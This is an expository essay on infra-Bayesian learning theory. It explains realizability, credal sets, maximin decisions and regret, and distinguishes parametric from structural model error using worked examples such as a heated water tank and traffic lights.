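# Infra-Bayesian hypotheses and structural errors in world models

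## Realizability, credal sets and worst-case choice

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of learning and decision-making for agents whose models of the world are never exactly right. In the usual theory, an agent starts with a collection of complete descriptions of its environment and has to find out which one is correct. In infra-Bayesianism, a description may fix some features of the environment and leave the rest open, and the agent prepares for the worst that the open part allows. The practical question is what anyone can still guarantee about the results when a learning system relies on a world model that is certain to be wrong somewhere. The same question applies to a verifier, a program that checks a plan against such a model before anyone carries the plan out.

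Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, have developed the theory since 2020. They presented it that August in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, the first of a series of posts. Appel says there that Kosoy originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and fleshed out the proofs. The two now recommend Brittany Gelb's *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* to newcomers instead, because the notation in their own posts is obsolete and they did not write them to teach. The theory's main ingredient is older and comes from imprecise probability, a field that represents a belief as a set of probability distributions. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Kosoy said the novelty was in connecting that field to reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from rewards,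 and in generalizing it in certain ways.

### Bayesian learning with and without a true hypothesis

A *hypothesis class* is the set of descriptions of the environment that a learner can consider. A Bayesian learner gives each hypothesis in the class a starting probability, the *prior*. After each observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's probability by the probability of the observation under that hypothesis, then rescales the results so that they sum to one. Suppose a coin lands heads either 50 or 80 percent of the time, and the learner starts by giving each hypothesis a probability of 0.5. Three heads in a row have a probability of 0.125 under the first hypothesis and 0.512 under the second, so observing them raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to about 0.8.

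A hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero, since no amount of multiplying can revive it. And some environments have to start there. As Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, points out, the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory rule out an agent that begins by treating every environment as possible. So a lot depends on whether the truth is in the class. *Realizability* is the assumption that one hypothesis in the class describes the environment exactly. If that hypothesis also has some positive prior probability, however small, Bayesian learning comes with a strong guarantee: the learner's predictions eventually match what happens along the course of action that it actually follows. (Its beliefs about what other courses would have brought can stay wrong.)

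Gelb uses coin flips to illustrate what happens without realizability. The learner assumes that the flips are independent, that the coin has a fixed unknown bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. Under these assumptions the probability of heads on the next flip follows Laplace's rule of succession:

(heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

If the data come from a biased coin, this forecast converges to the coin's bias. When the sequence instead alternates between heads and tails, which no hypothesis in the class describes, the forecast settles at one half. The learner misses the pattern but gets the frequency right, and no hypothesis in its class would do better. In the next example, the runs double in length: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails, and so on.

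| Run just finished | Heads so far | Flips so far | Forecast of heads | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 heads | 5 | 7 | 0.67 | 8 tails |
| 8 tails | 5 | 15 | 0.35 | 16 heads |
| 16 heads | 21 | 31 | 0.67 | 32 tails |
| 32 tails | 21 | 63 | 0.34 | 64 heads |

At the end of every run, the learner gives a probability of about two thirds to the outcome that is about to stop appearing. The forecast then needs roughly a third of the next run to get back to one half, so the stretches of bad forecasts grow along with the runs. In the run of 1,024 heads, the learner favours tails for the first 341 flips. More data also makes the learner more confident in its bad estimate. Just before that run, after 1,023 flips, its probability for the coin's bias forms a narrow peak around one third, with almost nothing above 0.4. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) warn in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement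 Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* that a Bayesian agent can become confidently wrong when its hypothesis class is wrong.

Every hypothesis is false in the alternating sequence too, yet the learner does fairly well there. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) gives conditions under which a Bayesian learner can still concentrate on the hypotheses nearest to the truth when all of them are wrong. Distance here means the rate at which evidence accumulates against a hypothesis. One condition, which helps separate the two cases, is that this rate converges to a limit for each hypothesis. The alternating sequence meets this condition, but in the doubling sequence the share of heads swings between one third and two thirds forever, so the best-fitting bias keeps changing and no hypothesis stays nearest to the truth.

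Several of Shalizi's conditions concern the source of the data as well as the prior, and Shalizi found no way to guarantee convergence through conditions on the prior alone. This makes convergence hard to guarantee in advance, because the learner does not know the source. Kosoy raised a similar objection on AXRP. Guarantees for a wrong hypothesis class exist if the environment is ergodic, which means roughly that everything in it converges to a stationary distribution, but Kosoy considers that assumption far too strong for realistic cases.

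### Why an exact description is out of reach

An agent in the physical world is too small to solve this problem by enlarging its hypothesis class until it contains the truth. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) observe in *Embedded Agency* that such an agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it, so it has no room for an accurate, detailed model of the whole. Bayesian reasoning works by ruling out wrong hypotheses about the world, but this agent cannot store even one correct hypothesis.

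The same point holds for computation. An agent has to work with its hypotheses, so in practice each of them must take less computation than the agent itself, while a world that contains the agent takes at least as much. Appel and Kosoy (2025) conclude in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that a hypothesis class containing the exact laws of physics would be far too big for any learner to work with. Idealized agents have a similar problem. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a perfect learner, considers every computable environment and, under some assumptions, does reasonably well in all of them. But AIXI is itself uncomputable, so a world that contains it falls outside the class. Kosoy gives the everyday example that nobody can give you a reliable prediction of your own next act, because you might do the opposite after hearing it.

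Other agents can make realizability fail even when the rest of the world is simple. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) describes two players who know the rules of their game but not each other's strategy. Each assumes that the other's strategy belongs to some class, but a strategy that does well against everything in that class may itself lie outside it. If one player uses such a strategy, the other player's hypotheses do not cover it. The *grain of truth problem* is to find a natural and general class that avoids this, and it remains open despite some recent progress.

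One commenter on Gelb's post doubted that computational limits matter so much, because a learner can sometimes identify a truth that it could never simulate. Suppose a learner knows that an unknown function takes a network of points and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of points that are all linked to each other) or the size of its largest independent set (a set of points with no links among them). No efficient learner can compute either function in general, but a single query distinguishes them. On a network of *n* points that are all linked to each other, the first function returns *n* and the second returns 1. Another commenter accepted this but thought such cases contrived, and found it extremely implausible that a class which people can specify in practice, and which a learner can feasibly learn, would contain an exact description of the real universe. This is a judgement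 of plausibility, not a theorem, but it seems right, because in the clique example somebody has already narrowed the possibilities down to two functions, and nobody can do that for the universe.

*Agnostic* learning is an established way to do without realizability. The learner assumes nothing about the environment and aims only to do about as well as the best strategy from a given collection. This often works for supervised learning, where a system learns from labelled examples. Kosoy and Pathak report that such guarantees are hard to obtain in other settings, and that agnostic reinforcement learning usually requires an infeasible amount of data. Infra-Bayesianism is intermediate between assuming realizability and agnostic learning, because the learner assumes something about the environment, but much less than a full description.

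### Credal sets and the maximin rule

Kosoy explained on AXRP why a single probability distribution is the wrong tool, using an example like this one. In an infinite sequence of bits, every even-numbered bit is zero, while the odd-numbered bits follow no pattern that the agent could compute. Any single distribution, including an average of several, assigns definite probabilities to the odd-numbered bits. To express what the agent knows about the even-numbered bits and nothing more, one needs the set of *all* distributions under which those bits are zero.

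Such a set is a *credal set*, a closed convex set of probability distributions, none of which the agent treats as more likely than the others. Convex means that the set includes every mixture of its members, and closed means that it includes its boundary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) attributes the term to Isaac Levi. Uncertainty to which an agent assigns no probabilities is called *Knightian uncertainty*, after the economist Frank Knight, and a credal set is a way to represent it.

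*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024) uses a classic puzzle by Daniel Ellsberg to show how an agent can make decisions with a credal set. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. A second holds 100 balls, red and black in an unknown proportion. For each urn, people price a bet on red and a bet on black, each of which pays 100 dollars if a ball drawn from that urn is the right color. People usually give red and black the same price within each urn, but they price both bets on the second urn lower.

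No single probability produces these prices. If *p* is the probability of drawing red from the second urn, the bet on red is worth 100*p* dollars and the bet on black 100(1 − *p*), which add up to 100 for any *p*. The two bets on the first urn also add up to 100, so the bets on the second urn cannot both be worth less than those on the first.

Now replace *p* with a range, and let red have a probability anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The *lower expectation* of a quantity is its smallest expected value over all distributions in the credal set. For the bet on red, the worst case is a probability of 0.4, which makes the bet worth 40 dollars. For the bet on black, the worst case lies at the other end: red has probability 0.6, black has 0.4, and this bet too is worth 40. For the first urn the range shrinks to the single point 0.5, and both bets are worth 50. That is the pattern people show. The *maximin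 rule* turns these values into decisions. The agent picks the action *a* with the highest lower expectation,

maximize over *a*: min over *P* in *K* of E<sub>*P*</sub>[*r*(*a*, *y*)]

where *K* is the credal set, *y* the outcome and *r* the reward. At a price of 45 dollars, an agent that follows the rule buys either bet on the first urn and declines either bet on the second.

The agent values each bet on the second urn at 40 dollars because it judges each bet by its own worst case. This differs from believing that red has a probability of 0.4, since an agent with that belief would pay up to 60 dollars for the bet on black. The values also do not add up, because holding both bets guarantees 100 dollars. If the agent tosses a coin and bets on red after heads and on black after tails, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, so the random choice is worth 50 dollars. This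 assumes that nobody can adjust the urn to the toss. An agent with a credal set can therefore sometimes gain by randomizing, which a Bayesian agent never does, as Kosoy notes.

The calculation has the form of a game against an imagined opponent, conventionally called *nature*, who always picks the least favourable distribution. Kosoy treats nature as a mathematical device for expressing caution about the part of the uncertainty that has no probabilities, and does not suppose that the agent has a real adversary.

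How people choose between such bets is less settled than textbooks suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments in which the pattern is rarer than researchers had thought, and a rival explanation that people suspect whoever offers the bet has an advantage over them. This matters little for infra-Bayesianism, because its argument for credal sets rests on the failure of realizability and does not depend on human psychology.

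### Regret

The usual measure of a learner's performance is *regret*, which is the reward it could have expected had it known the environment, minus the reward it can expect when it has to learn. The simplest setting is the *bandit* problem, in which an agent picks one of several actions on each round and receives a reward. If the best action yields 0.6 per round on average and the agent keeps choosing one that yields 0.5, its regret after 1,000 rounds is 100. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its average regret per round shrinks towards zero. The standard algorithm UCB, which always picks the action with the highest optimistic estimate, achieves this when each action has a fixed distribution of rewards. With ten actions and rewards between −1 and 1, the bound Kosoy quotes for UCB's regret is less than 0.1 per round over a million rounds, and about 0.01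 over a hundred million.

This benchmark presupposes that there is such a thing as the expected reward of an action. In infra-Bayesianism there may not be. A *partial hypothesis* is a rule that assigns to each action a credal set of outcomes instead of one distribution, and on each round nature may pick a different distribution from the set, possibly in response to everything that has happened so far. The benchmark therefore has to change. The *maximin value* of a hypothesis is the highest expected reward that an action can guarantee against the worst distribution the hypothesis allows, and regret becomes

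regret = (number of rounds × maximin value) − expected total reward

for a hypothesis that is true, in the sense that its credal sets contain whatever the environment does.

The second urn shows how much weaker this standard is. An agent bets on red or black for 1,000 rounds, without tossing a coin to choose, under the hypothesis that red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. The maximin value is 40 dollars per round. If red in fact has a probability of 0.6 in every round and the agent always bets on black, it earns 40 dollars per round on average, so its regret against the maximin value is zero. The best action in that environment is to bet on red, which earns 60 dollars per round on average, so the agent's regret against that action is 20,000 dollars over the 1,000 rounds.

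Under this standard, the agent must still learn when the class contains more than one hypothesis. A second hypothesis might put the probability of red between 0.7 and 0.9. Its maximin value would be 70 dollars, from betting on red. If this hypothesis is true, an agent that keeps betting on black earns at most 30 dollars per round and incurs regret of at least 40 dollars per round. To keep its regret low whichever hypothesis is true, the agent has to infer from the draws which range applies.

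Researchers who study learning against an adversary usually measure regret against the best single action in hindsight, a more demanding benchmark than the maximin value. Appel and Kosoy explain in a footnote that they use the maximin value to avoid an impossibility result. In some environments with a changing state, regret against the best single action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the horizon, the number of steps in an episode.

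## Parametric and structural error

These regret guarantees presuppose a true hypothesis, but a world model can fail to be true in two ways. Most models are formulas with some numbers left open, and fitting a model means choosing those numbers. If some choice would make the model true, its error is *parametric*, and enough informative data will usually remove it. If no choice would, the error is *structural*. *Decision Making under Model Misspecification* (Dellaporta, O'Hara and Damoulas, 2025) makes the same distinction, calling a model misspecified if the distribution that generates the data lies outside the family of distributions the model's parameters can produce. For a model that guides action, being true includes being right about what would happen under actions that nobody has tried yet.

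### Four errors in a heated tank

An electric heater warms a tank of water, and a controller uses a model to set the heater's power. The model predicts the temperature one minute ahead:

next temperature = *T* + *a* × *u* − *c* × (*T* − 20)

*T* is the current temperature in degrees Celsius, *u* is the power in kilowatts, and 20 is the temperature of the room. The number *a* is the warming per minute from one kilowatt, and *c* is the rate at which heat escapes. Suppose the real tank follows this formula, apart from small random errors, with *a* = 0.4 and *c* = 0.01. Water at 60 degrees then loses 0.4 degrees a minute, so one kilowatt keeps its temperature steady.

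Limescale has weakened the heater, but the model still uses the old coefficient, *a* = 0.5. The controller therefore supplies 0.8 kilowatts to hold the water at 60 degrees, which is too little, and the water slowly cools. The error is parametric because changing *a* to 0.4 would make the model true.

**An omitted variable.** The room cools to 10 degrees at night, so water at 60 degrees loses 0.5 degrees a minute instead of 0.4. The error is structural because, for a given water temperature and power, the formula predicts the same change at noon and at midnight whatever the values of *a* and *c*.

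The water's temperature determines the thermometer's reading, but a designer has drawn this causal arrow backwards and set the water's temperature equal to *b* times the reading. With *b* = 1, the model fits every record of normal operation. It also predicts that warming the thermometer by hand will warm the water, when in fact the controller would cut the power and the water would cool. Setting *b* to zero removes this false prediction, but the model then no longer captures the ordinary agreement between thermometer and water. No value of *b* lets the model both capture that agreement and correctly predict what happens when someone warms the thermometer.

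**An outcome the model cannot express.** Suppose the tank cracks and the water runs out. Every outcome in the model is a water temperature, and an empty tank has none, so no setting of *a* and *c* gives this event a probability.

### The line depends on the class

An engineer who suspects the night-time problem can add a term to the formula, − *d* × *night*, where *night* is 1 at night and 0 by day. The enlarged model is true when *d* is 0.1, the extra cooling per minute. The old model is the special case in which *d* is fixed at zero, so its structural error is only a wrong value of *d* in the larger class. Conversely, if the engineer fixes *a* at 0.5 and lets the data adjust only *c*, the error from the limescale becomes structural.

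The other two errors work the same way. A class that allows the arrow between water and thermometer to point in either direction includes the correct direction, and a class with "empty" on its list of outcomes can estimate how often tanks crack. Whether an error is structural therefore depends on both the world and the hypothesis class. This doesn't help the learner, though, because in each case somebody had to think of the missing possibility first.

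One could try to enlarge the class without knowing what is missing. O'Hagan (2016), in *UQ and Inverting Imperfect Models*, tests this on an imaginary machine that turns effort into work. At low effort it yields 0.65 units of work per unit of effort, but friction takes a growing share as effort rises. The model leaves out friction and is a straight line through the origin. The table gives the fitted slope, with its standard error in parentheses, for data from two ranges of effort.

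| Observations | Effort from 0.1 to 2 | Effort from 2 to 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 0.549 (0.063) | 0.533 (0.023) |
| 31 | 0.656 (0.038) | 0.529 (0.011) |
| 91 | 0.611 (0.021) | 0.528 (0.007) |
| Unlimited | 0.605 (0) | 0.529 (0) |

In the high range, the estimate is five standard errors from the true value of 0.65 after 11 observations and 17 standard errors away after 91. The error is harder to detect in the low range, where the true value stays within two standard errors of the estimate up to 91 observations. With unlimited data, though, the estimate settles at 0.605 with no uncertainty.

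O'Hagan then adds an unknown smooth function to the straight line to absorb whatever the line misses. This makes the structural error formally parametric, because the class now contains the truth. Predictions within the range of the data become accurate and improve with more observations, but predictions far outside that range remain unreliable. The slope also remains undetermined, because for any slope some function makes up the difference exactly. Brynjarsdottir and O'Hagan, who studied the same machine at greater length, recovered the true slope only when they also supplied realistic prior information about what the line misses, which the added function does not provide.

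### Why uncertainty balls shrink past the truth

One safeguard is to apply the maximin rule to a credal set around the fitted distribution. In *distributionally robust optimization*, this set is usually a ball, which contains all distributions within some distance of an estimate. The way people choose the radius matters.

Researchers in distributionally robust optimization usually make the ball of candidate distributions just large enough to contain the true distribution with high probability, say 95 percent. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) gives the standard result, and *Decision-dependent distributionally robust standard quadratic optimization with Wasserstein ambiguity* (2026) still uses this condition to set the radius. The radius then measures sampling error, the error from having finitely many observations, and it falls towards zero as data accumulate. Shrinking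 the radius is sound if the ball is centred on the raw data and future observations come from the same source, because the centre then approaches the true distribution.

But raw data make an expensive centre. By the 2019 result, halving the radius can take about a thousand times as many observations when each outcome consists of ten numbers. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022), in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*, avoid this cost by centring the ball on a fitted model. Their bound on the distance between the truth and the fitted model has two parts:

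distance ≤ misspecification error + sampling error

More data reduces the sampling error but not the misspecification error. If the radius shrinks with the sampling error alone, it can eventually become too small to include the truth.

An engineer switches the tank's heater off for a minute at a time, always with the water at 60 degrees, and measures how much the water cools. Half of the measurements are from the day, when the water cools by 0.4 degrees on average, and half are from the night, when it cools by 0.5. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.2 degrees. The model has no variable for the time of day, so its fitted cooling rate is about 0.45 degrees per minute. The engineer surrounds the fitted distribution with a ball whose radius is two standard errors, or 0.4/√*n* after *n* measurements. Distance is measured as *Wasserstein distance*, the smallest average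 shift in outcomes that turns one distribution into the other. For two bell curves of equal width, this is the gap between their centres, so the night-time distribution is 0.05 from the fitted one.

| Measurements | Radius | Worst cooling rate in the ball | Is the night-time distribution inside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.10 | 0.55 | Yes |
| 64 | 0.05 | 0.50 | Just |
| 400 | 0.02 | 0.47 | No |
| 10,000 | 0.004 | 0.454 | No |

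After 16 measurements, a controller that supplies enough heat for the worst case in the ball keeps the water warm at night. More data make its plan worse, because after 400 measurements it supplies too little heat and the water starts to cool by 0.03 degrees a minute.

The remedy is to enlarge the radius to allow for misspecification, but someone has to know by how much. Dellaporta and colleagues describe the dilemma. If the decision-maker trusts the model, the set may exclude the true distribution, and the decision will be too optimistic. If the decision-maker enlarges the set until it includes the true distribution, it also includes many implausible ones, and the decision becomes too cautious. In one of their examples, a fifth of the data are outliers. Under the standard Bayesian construction, the true distribution is 0.42 from the fitted model, while a distribution with far too high a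 mean is only 0.17 away, so any ball around the fitted model that contains the first also contains the second. With a fitting method and a distance that are less sensitive to outliers, the true distribution is the closer of the two (0.55 versus 0.65), so a ball can contain it and exclude the other. A good radius is then possible, but the method does not determine its value.

A credal set does not have to be a ball or shrink as data accumulate. The engineer could assume that the average cooling rate lies between 0.3 and 0.6 degrees a minute at all times, and that range would still include the true night-time rate however many measurements she took from the two halves of the day. Appel and Kosoy point out that most work on robust reinforcement learning assumes balls and also trains the agent at their centres, typically in a simulation that the learner can model exactly. They drop both assumptions,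 so their agent learns directly from the real environment.

### Unmodelled dynamics in control engineering

Control engineers have long worked with a version of this distinction. Schuster (2020), in *System Identification and Robust Control*, separates parametric uncertainty, where engineers know a system's structure but not all of its parameter values, from *unmodelled dynamics*, where the model omits part of the system's behaviour. Schuster adds that any model of a real system has some unmodelled dynamics. Confusingly, engineers also call parametric uncertainty "structured", so structural error falls under their "unstructured" uncertainty.

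Robust control deals with missing behaviour by limiting its size without describing it. A common form is

real response = model response × (1 + *w*Δ)

where Δ can be any stable response of magnitude at most one, and *w* sets the largest relative error at each frequency. The engineer then looks for a controller that keeps the system stable for every such Δ. In one of Schuster's examples, the allowed error rises from 33 percent for slow signals to 525 percent for fast ones, and the engineer has to cut the strength of the controller from 1.13 to 0.31 to meet the condition. The result is a real guarantee against structural error, but as *Physical AI* (2026) notes, it extends only to uncertainty that somebody has identified and bounded.

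Adaptive controllers, which adjust their own parameters as they run, show what can go wrong without such a bound. By the end of the 1970s, researchers had proved several of these algorithms stable for systems with unknown parameters. The proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the system's structure, including its *relative degree*, which is roughly the number of stages of lag between input and output. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when that assumption fails. They took an algorithm designed for a system with one lag and applied it to one that also had a faster, second-order component. The controller had to hold the output at 2 while an oscillation of amplitude 0.5 disturbed the measurement. The output appeared to settle, but one of the controller's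 parameters kept drifting until the whole system became unstable.

The cause lies in the rule for adjusting the parameters, which changes each one at a rate proportional to the current error multiplied by a measured signal. If the structure is right and nothing disturbs the system, some setting brings the error to zero and the adjustment stops. In the simulation, the error kept oscillating at the same frequency as the signal, so their product did not average out to zero and the parameter kept growing. This strengthened the feedback until it destabilized the fast component that the model lacked. Rohrs and colleagues concluded that even a tiny disturbance would have this effect if it lasted long enough. The algorithm kept adjusting parameters in response to a structural error that no parameter setting could remove.

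Later researchers found ways to stop the drift. *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* (Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues, 2013) proved that confining the parameters to a fixed range keeps the system's signals bounded for a class of unmodelled dynamics that includes the 1983 example. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (2026) proves stability for a much broader family of systems, as long as the unmodelled part stays below a threshold. A more accurate model does not necessarily make this condition easier to meet, because enlarging a neural network model may reduce the unmodelled part but can also lower the threshold.

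### The economists' criterion

In economics, *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* (Hansen and Sargent, 2020) distinguishes *risk*, the randomness within a given model, *ambiguity* about which model in a set is best, and the fear of *misspecification*, that every model in the set is wrong. For the tank, the random errors around the formula are risk. An engineer who cannot decide between *a* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.5 faces ambiguity, and one who doubts the formula itself fears misspecification.

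Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2025), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, derive a rule for such a doubter from axioms about rational preference. It gives an action *f* the value

*V*(*f*) = min over all *p* of { E<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*(*f*)] + min over *q* in *Q* of *c*(*p*, *q*) }

*Q* is the set of *structured models*, which the decision-maker has scientific or other substantive reasons to consider. The outer minimum ranges over every probability distribution *p*, including ones that nobody has a particular reason to believe. The term E<sub>*p*</sub>[*u*(*f*)] is the expected utility of the action if *p* is right. The last term is a penalty for the distance between *p* and the nearest structured model, and it is zero only when *p* is in *Q*. A distribution outside *Q* therefore determines the minimum only if its expected utility is low enough to offset the penalty.

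In the most tractable version, the penalty is a positive number λ times the *relative entropy* of *p* with respect to *q*, which measures how quickly data from *p* would reveal that *q* is wrong. A lower λ expresses a greater fear that the model is wrong. Suppose that *Q* holds a single model, under which a plan keeps the water warm with probability 0.9, and that warm water has a utility of 100 and cold water 0. If λ is infinite, *p* must equal *q* and the plan is worth 90. With λ = 50, the worst choice of *p* raises the probability of cold water to about 0.45. Expected utility falls to 55, the penalty adds back 20, and the plan is worth 75. With λ = 20, the plan is worth 45.

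When λ is infinite and *Q* contains several models, the criterion reduces to the maximin rule over *Q*. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a decision-maker who follows this rule "misspecification neutral", since such a decision-maker is cautious about which model in *Q* is right but gives no weight to models outside *Q*. By this standard, an infra-Bayesian agent with a single partial hypothesis is misspecification neutral about its credal set, so all of its protection against structural error comes from what the set already contains.

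A finite λ allows for distributions outside the set, but only over outcomes to which some structured model gives positive probability, because relative entropy is infinite whenever *p* gives positive probability to something that *q* gives probability zero. One of the axioms also requires indifference between two actions if every structured model gives probability one to the event that they have the same result. Suppose the engineer adds a cracked tank to the list of outcomes, but every model in *Q* gives it probability zero. Two plans that differ only in what happens after a crack then receive the same value, even if one of them floods the building.

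## When a partial hypothesis counts as true

The engineer's wide range for the tank's cooling rate is correct by day and by night, although it leaves out the difference between them. Infra-Bayesian guarantees require a hypothesis to be right only in this undemanding way, which Appel and Kosoy define precisely. On each round the agent picks an action *a* and observes an outcome. A hypothesis *M* assigns to each action a credal set *M*(*a*). The environment, written θ, is a rule that takes the history *h* of earlier actions and outcomes and gives a distribution θ(*h*)(*a*) for each action the agent might take next. The environment is *consistent* with *M*, written θ ⊨ *M*, if

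θ(*h*)(*a*) ∈ *M*(*a*) for every history *h* and every action *a*.

*M* is then a true hypothesis.

The credal set for an action stays the same from round to round, but the distribution inside it may change. For example, somebody could replace the second urn, where red has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, after every draw or only after the agent wins. The hypothesis stays true as long as each new urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls. The environment also has a separate distribution for each action, so the urn may depend on the current bet. An agent that tosses a coin to choose its bet therefore gains nothing here, unless the toss counts as an action.

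The condition covers every history and every action, so a hypothesis can be false because of an action that nobody ever tries. Past rounds cannot prove a hypothesis true, since the next distribution may fall outside the credal set.

Several hypotheses can be true at once. Suppose an urn also contains green balls. One hypothesis is that red has a probability of at least 0.3, another is that black does, and both are true. A bet that pays 100 dollars on "red or black" is worth at least 30 dollars under either hypothesis alone, and at least 60 under the two together. Appel and Kosoy note that an agent with low regret against every hypothesis in its class earns, on average, at least about as much as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. Here the guarantee is 30 dollars, or 60 if the class also contains the combined hypothesis.

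The agent doesn't have to work out exactly how much freedom nature has. Kosoy and Pathak point out that if nature only ever uses a small part of what a hypothesis allows, the agent cannot distinguish that hypothesis from a narrower one. This does no harm, because the agent doesn't need to know about options that nature never takes.

### Traffic lights and unpredictable drivers

Kosoy's thesis on imprecise bandits has a small example of a hypothesis that deliberately leaves something important unspecified. A city has three roads. One runs from a suburb to the beach, another from the same suburb to the cinema, and the third crosses both, with a traffic light at each crossing. Every day a controller sets the lengths of the red and green phases, then observes how many trips people made on each road. It tries to minimize drivers' total waiting time.

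If a light is red for *r* seconds and then green for *g* seconds, a driver meets a red light with probability *r*/(*r* + *g*) and then waits *r*/2 seconds on average. The expected wait is therefore

*r*² / (2(*r* + *g*)).

Kosoy assumes that the suburb's residents want a constant amount of leisure, so their trips to the beach and the cinema have a fixed expected total. How they divide those trips depends on the weather, the films and possibly the traffic lights. A hypothesis consists of two numbers, the expected trips from the suburb and the expected trips on the crossing road. Its credal set contains every distribution with those expectations. The controller has to learn the two numbers, but it doesn't have to predict how residents divide their trips.

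Suppose there are 600 and 300 trips a day, and each light has a 60-second cycle. The table compares two settings by expected total waiting time per day, in seconds. In the second setting, drivers to the beach get 40 seconds of green and 20 of red, while drivers to the cinema get the reverse.

| Setting | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds of each colour at both lights | 9,000 | 9,000 |
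| Beach road favoured | 7,000 | 13,000 |

Under the maximin rule, the controller uses the even setting, because no other setting with a 60-second cycle has a better worst case. But the best setting depends on the two numbers. With 900 trips from the suburb instead of 600, the controller should cut the red phase for the suburb's drivers to 24 seconds.

Standard bandit theory fits this problem badly. The split fluctuates in ways that no fixed distribution describes, and drivers may abruptly change their destination when a light passes some threshold, so results for one setting are weak evidence about similar ones. For such cases, Kosoy suggests a general method in which the designer starts from a simulation with unknown parameters, includes those that stay roughly constant in the hypothesis, and leaves those that change unpredictably to nature.

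The hypothesis can still be false. If a festival raises the expected total to 900 trips, the even setting leads to a loss of 11,250 seconds a day, well above the guaranteed maximum of 9,000. A weekly pattern is harder to notice because it can leave the long-run average unchanged. Suppose residents are expected to make 550 trips on each weekday and 725 on each weekend day. The average is still 600, but the definition requires the right expectation after every history, and after five weekdays the expected total for the next day is 725. Every hypothesis in Kosoy's class fixes a single expected total, so none is true.

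This error is harmless if the controller keeps the even setting all week. Waiting time is proportional to the number of trips, so it still averages 9,000 seconds a day. A hypothesis's guarantee holds whenever the hypothesis is true, but it can also happen to hold when the hypothesis is false.

### From exact to far off

A false hypothesis can miss the truth by a little or by a lot. Appel and Kosoy have a measure of how far one credal set, Ψ, is from lying inside another, Φ:

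*D*(Ψ → Φ) = max over μ in Ψ of min over ν in Φ of *D*(μ, ν)

The distance from Ψ to Φ is the largest distance from any distribution in Ψ to its nearest distribution in Φ. This measure is deliberately asymmetric. If a narrow set lies inside a wide one, the distance from the narrow set to the wide one is zero, but the distance in the other direction is not. Appel and Kosoy use the measure to compare a learner's estimates with the hypotheses in its class. It also works for comparing the environment with a hypothesis, if Ψ contains only the distribution θ(*h*)(*a*) and Φ is *M*(*a*). The hypothesis is true exactly when this distance is zero for every history and action.

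The table applies this to a suburb whose residents make 600 trips in expectation every day.

| Relation to the world | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | Each credal set contains one distribution, the correct one | A complete and correct distribution of trips on all three roads |
| True but partial | The distance is always zero, but some credal set contains several distributions | An expected total of 600, with the split left open |
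| False but close | The distance is sometimes positive but always small | An expected total of 610 |
| False and far | The distance is large after some history and action | An expected total of 900 |

An exact hypothesis of this form exists only if the split between beach and cinema follows the same distribution every day. Otherwise, even an agent with unlimited memory can't find one. Longer rounds help with some patterns. Appel and Kosoy allow a round to be a whole episode, in which the "action" is a plan for the episode and the "outcome" is everything that happens in it. If each round lasted a week, a hypothesis could describe how weekends differ from weekdays.

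There is no natural threshold for "close", because the right threshold depends on how much a given distance can reduce the expected reward. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the tank cracks barely changes the distribution of outcomes, yet the damage could outweigh everything else. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, as Appel and Kosoy assume, moving a thousandth of the probability changes the expected reward of a round by at most a thousandth.

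When someone objects that no hypothesis in a class is true, they may mean that none describes the environment exactly. This is ordinary non-realizability, and the infra-Bayesian guarantees still hold as long as some partial hypothesis is true. They may also mean that the environment is inconsistent with every hypothesis in the class, as in the suburb with the weekly rhythm. Appel and Kosoy define an algorithm's regret against *M* as its largest shortfall over all environments consistent with *M*, so a bound on regret does not limit the shortfall in an environment that is consistent with no hypothesis in the class. Any guarantee there needs a further argument.

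One can always prevent the second situation by adding the vacuous hypothesis, which allows every distribution for every action. It is true in every world, but it guarantees only the worst possible reward. More generally, widening a credal set keeps a true hypothesis true but never improves its guarantee. A smaller widening weakens the guarantee less. For example, a hypothesis that allows any expected total from 550 to 725 trips is true of the suburb with the weekly rhythm, and the best guaranteed waiting time rises only from 9,000 to about 9,850 seconds a day.

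### A weaker assumption of the same form

Realizability requires the class to contain an exact hypothesis, and infra-Bayesianism weakens this requirement to a true one. The two requirements coincide if every credal set has a single member. Kosoy and Pathak write that the known class still "contains a ground truth hypothesis", although each hypothesis specifies the environment only in part. In their version of the game, the adversary begins by choosing the true hypothesis from the learner's class. Appel and Kosoy likewise describe the infra-Bayesian realizability assumption as "much weaker and more realistic".

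It is fair to ask whether this only moves the problem. I think the gain is real, but limited.

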